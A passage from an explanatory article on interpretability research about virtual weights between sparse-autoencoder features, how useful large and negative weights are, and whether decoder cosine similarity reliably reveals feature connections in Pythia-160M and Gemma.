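where s is the activation of the source. Like ERA, this combines the weight with data about both ends of the connection. A large weight has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. The effectiveness of the "utions" weight was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing the same number of the smallest weights raised it far more. The researchers found effectiveness and an adapted version of ERA to be quite similar, so the improvement seems to come mainly from using data rather than from the exact formula.

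Large weights were sometimes meaningful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights favoured Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. An analyst who saw only the sizes of the weights couldn't tell which feature's weights to trust.

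Some negative weights were also useful between features that were rarely active together. One feature responded to line breaks in computer code, and its strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens. These weights increased the amount of other input the feature needed, which kept it from responding strongly to ordinary spaces. ERA and TWERA would largely miss this effect because the weights keep the target inactive. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated what the target's activation would have been without each weight.

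However, their results don't support discarding most of the matrix as interference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent lowered the loss on average, and their combined benefit was about 13 times the combined harm from the harmful weights. Many of the benefits were too small to matter individually, but the description left after pruning still had tens of millions of weights, far more than the original network.

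### Cosines between layers

Analysts can also look for connections without data by computing the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If a latent in one layer has nearly the same direction as a latent in the next, an analyst might conclude that the first feeds the second. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions, in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*.

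They trained three SAEs: one on the activations after layer 7, one on the activations after layer 8, and one on the output of layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They then searched for triples of an earlier latent, an MLP latent and a later latent that seemed related. To test a triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution on tokens where it and the earlier latent were both active. They counted the effect as strong if the later latent's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

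| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the later latent with the earlier latent and with the MLP latent. In Pythia, a cutoff of 0.7 would miss most of the strong effects. But there was a strong effect in 70 per cent of the triples whose MLP latent and later latent had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5 per cent of all triples.

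The result for Gemma is weaker, partly because the researchers tested only the top-ranked triples. When they instead ranked triples by the cosine between the MLP latent and the later latent, the top 30,000 included 68 per cent of the strong effects.

The percentages are of triples, not separate connections. If one MLP latent strongly affects a later latent, that pair can appear in many triples, each with a different earlier latent. A few connections with low cosines could therefore make up a large share of the total.

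A latent with a low cosine can also meet the definition of a strong effect. Suppose the later latent is active on 1 per cent of tokens, always with value 5, so that its standard deviation is about 0.5. An MLP latent with a cosine of 0.2 and an activation of 5 adds 0.2 · 5 = 1, or about two standard deviations, to a plain inner product with the later latent's direction. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect if the source is strongly active, and the cosine doesn't measure activation. SAEs also read through separate encoder weights, so the decoder cosine doesn't fully determine the connection even when the activations are known.

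Droste and colleagues interpret many of the strong effects as depending on the earlier and MLP latents together. In their main test, they removed only the MLP latent, which shows that it mattered but not that the earlier one was necessary. Removing earlier latents in a smaller experiment caused large changes in the MLP latents, which makes the interpretation more plausible.

### When a positive weight helps

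In the examples so far, most interference weights were useless or harmful. But when interference is constructive, overlap between features improves the output. In the earlier example where "December" and "Christmas" share a direction, all four entries of WᵀW are 0.5, and the total squared error over 100 samples is 0.5.

Suppose an analyst treats the two off-diagonal entries as noise and sets them to zero. In each of the four samples with both words, both readouts fall from 1 to 0.5, and the error rises from 0 to 0.5. In the one sample with a single word, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the absent word's readout is now correct. Removing the entries therefore raises the total error from 0.5 to 2.25.

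Whether these entries count as interference depends on which of Olah and colleagues' two definitions is used. The first compares the actual weights with ideal weights for the circuit. If the circuit's task is to copy each word, the ideal matrix is the identity, and the entries of 0.5 between the words are interference. The second uses the effect on the loss, which makes the entries useful. The loss-based definition is better suited to explaining the trained network, because the ideal matrix requires a dimension for each word, and this network has fewer dimensions than words.

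Weighting by co-activation would correctly keep the connection between "December" and "Christmas", but it would also keep a −1 entry between two features of the same set, even though that entry does harm whenever the set appears. Co-activation helps find connections that often have an effect, but to tell whether the effect is good or bad, an analyst also has to compare the network's output with the correct answer, with and without the connection.

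A negative bias can cancel the contribution of related words when "Christmas" itself is absent, so an analyst who looked only at the positive weights might expect many false positives that never occur.

The same weight can also help on one collection of text and hurt on another. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when correlations differ from those in the training data. If "December" and "Christmas" never appeared together in a new collection, the connection between them would double the error in every sample that contained either word. Analysts therefore need to collect co-activation statistics from the kind of text they want to explain.

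### What the weights leave open

Knowing every feature direction isn't always enough to recover the correlated sets, even assuming that training found the best arrangement. In the four-feature matrix, e1 has an overlap of −1 with −e1, so the two probably belong to different sets. But e1 has an overlap of zero with both e2 and −e2, so either could be in the same set as e1. With ten antipodal pairs in ten dimensions, there are 2¹⁰/2 = 512 ways to divide the features into two sets that each contain one feature from every pair. All 512 have the same expected loss under the earlier assumptions.

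If the overlap between two orthonormal sets is spread out, so that no feature in one set is orthogonal to any feature in the other, an analyst could identify the sets by grouping orthogonal features. This method assumes that co-occurring features are orthogonal, so it can't test whether they are. Grouping features with positive overlap has the same problem, and it also fails when common but independent features share a direction.

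Another difficulty is that real networks can use different weights for writing and reading, so two features can have a strong positive connection even if their directions are orthogonal.

Virtual weights between different parts of a transformer combine separate writing and reading weights. The connection from "IN" to "utions" shows that a large weight can be useless, but not whether two features in the same activation overlap. To test for a local almost-orthogonal basis, researchers need both the writing directions and the co-occurrence statistics.

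Interpreting virtual weights also requires reliable estimates of the features. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An analyst could calculate every virtual weight from such an SAE, but most of them might describe connections between directions that have no special role in the network.
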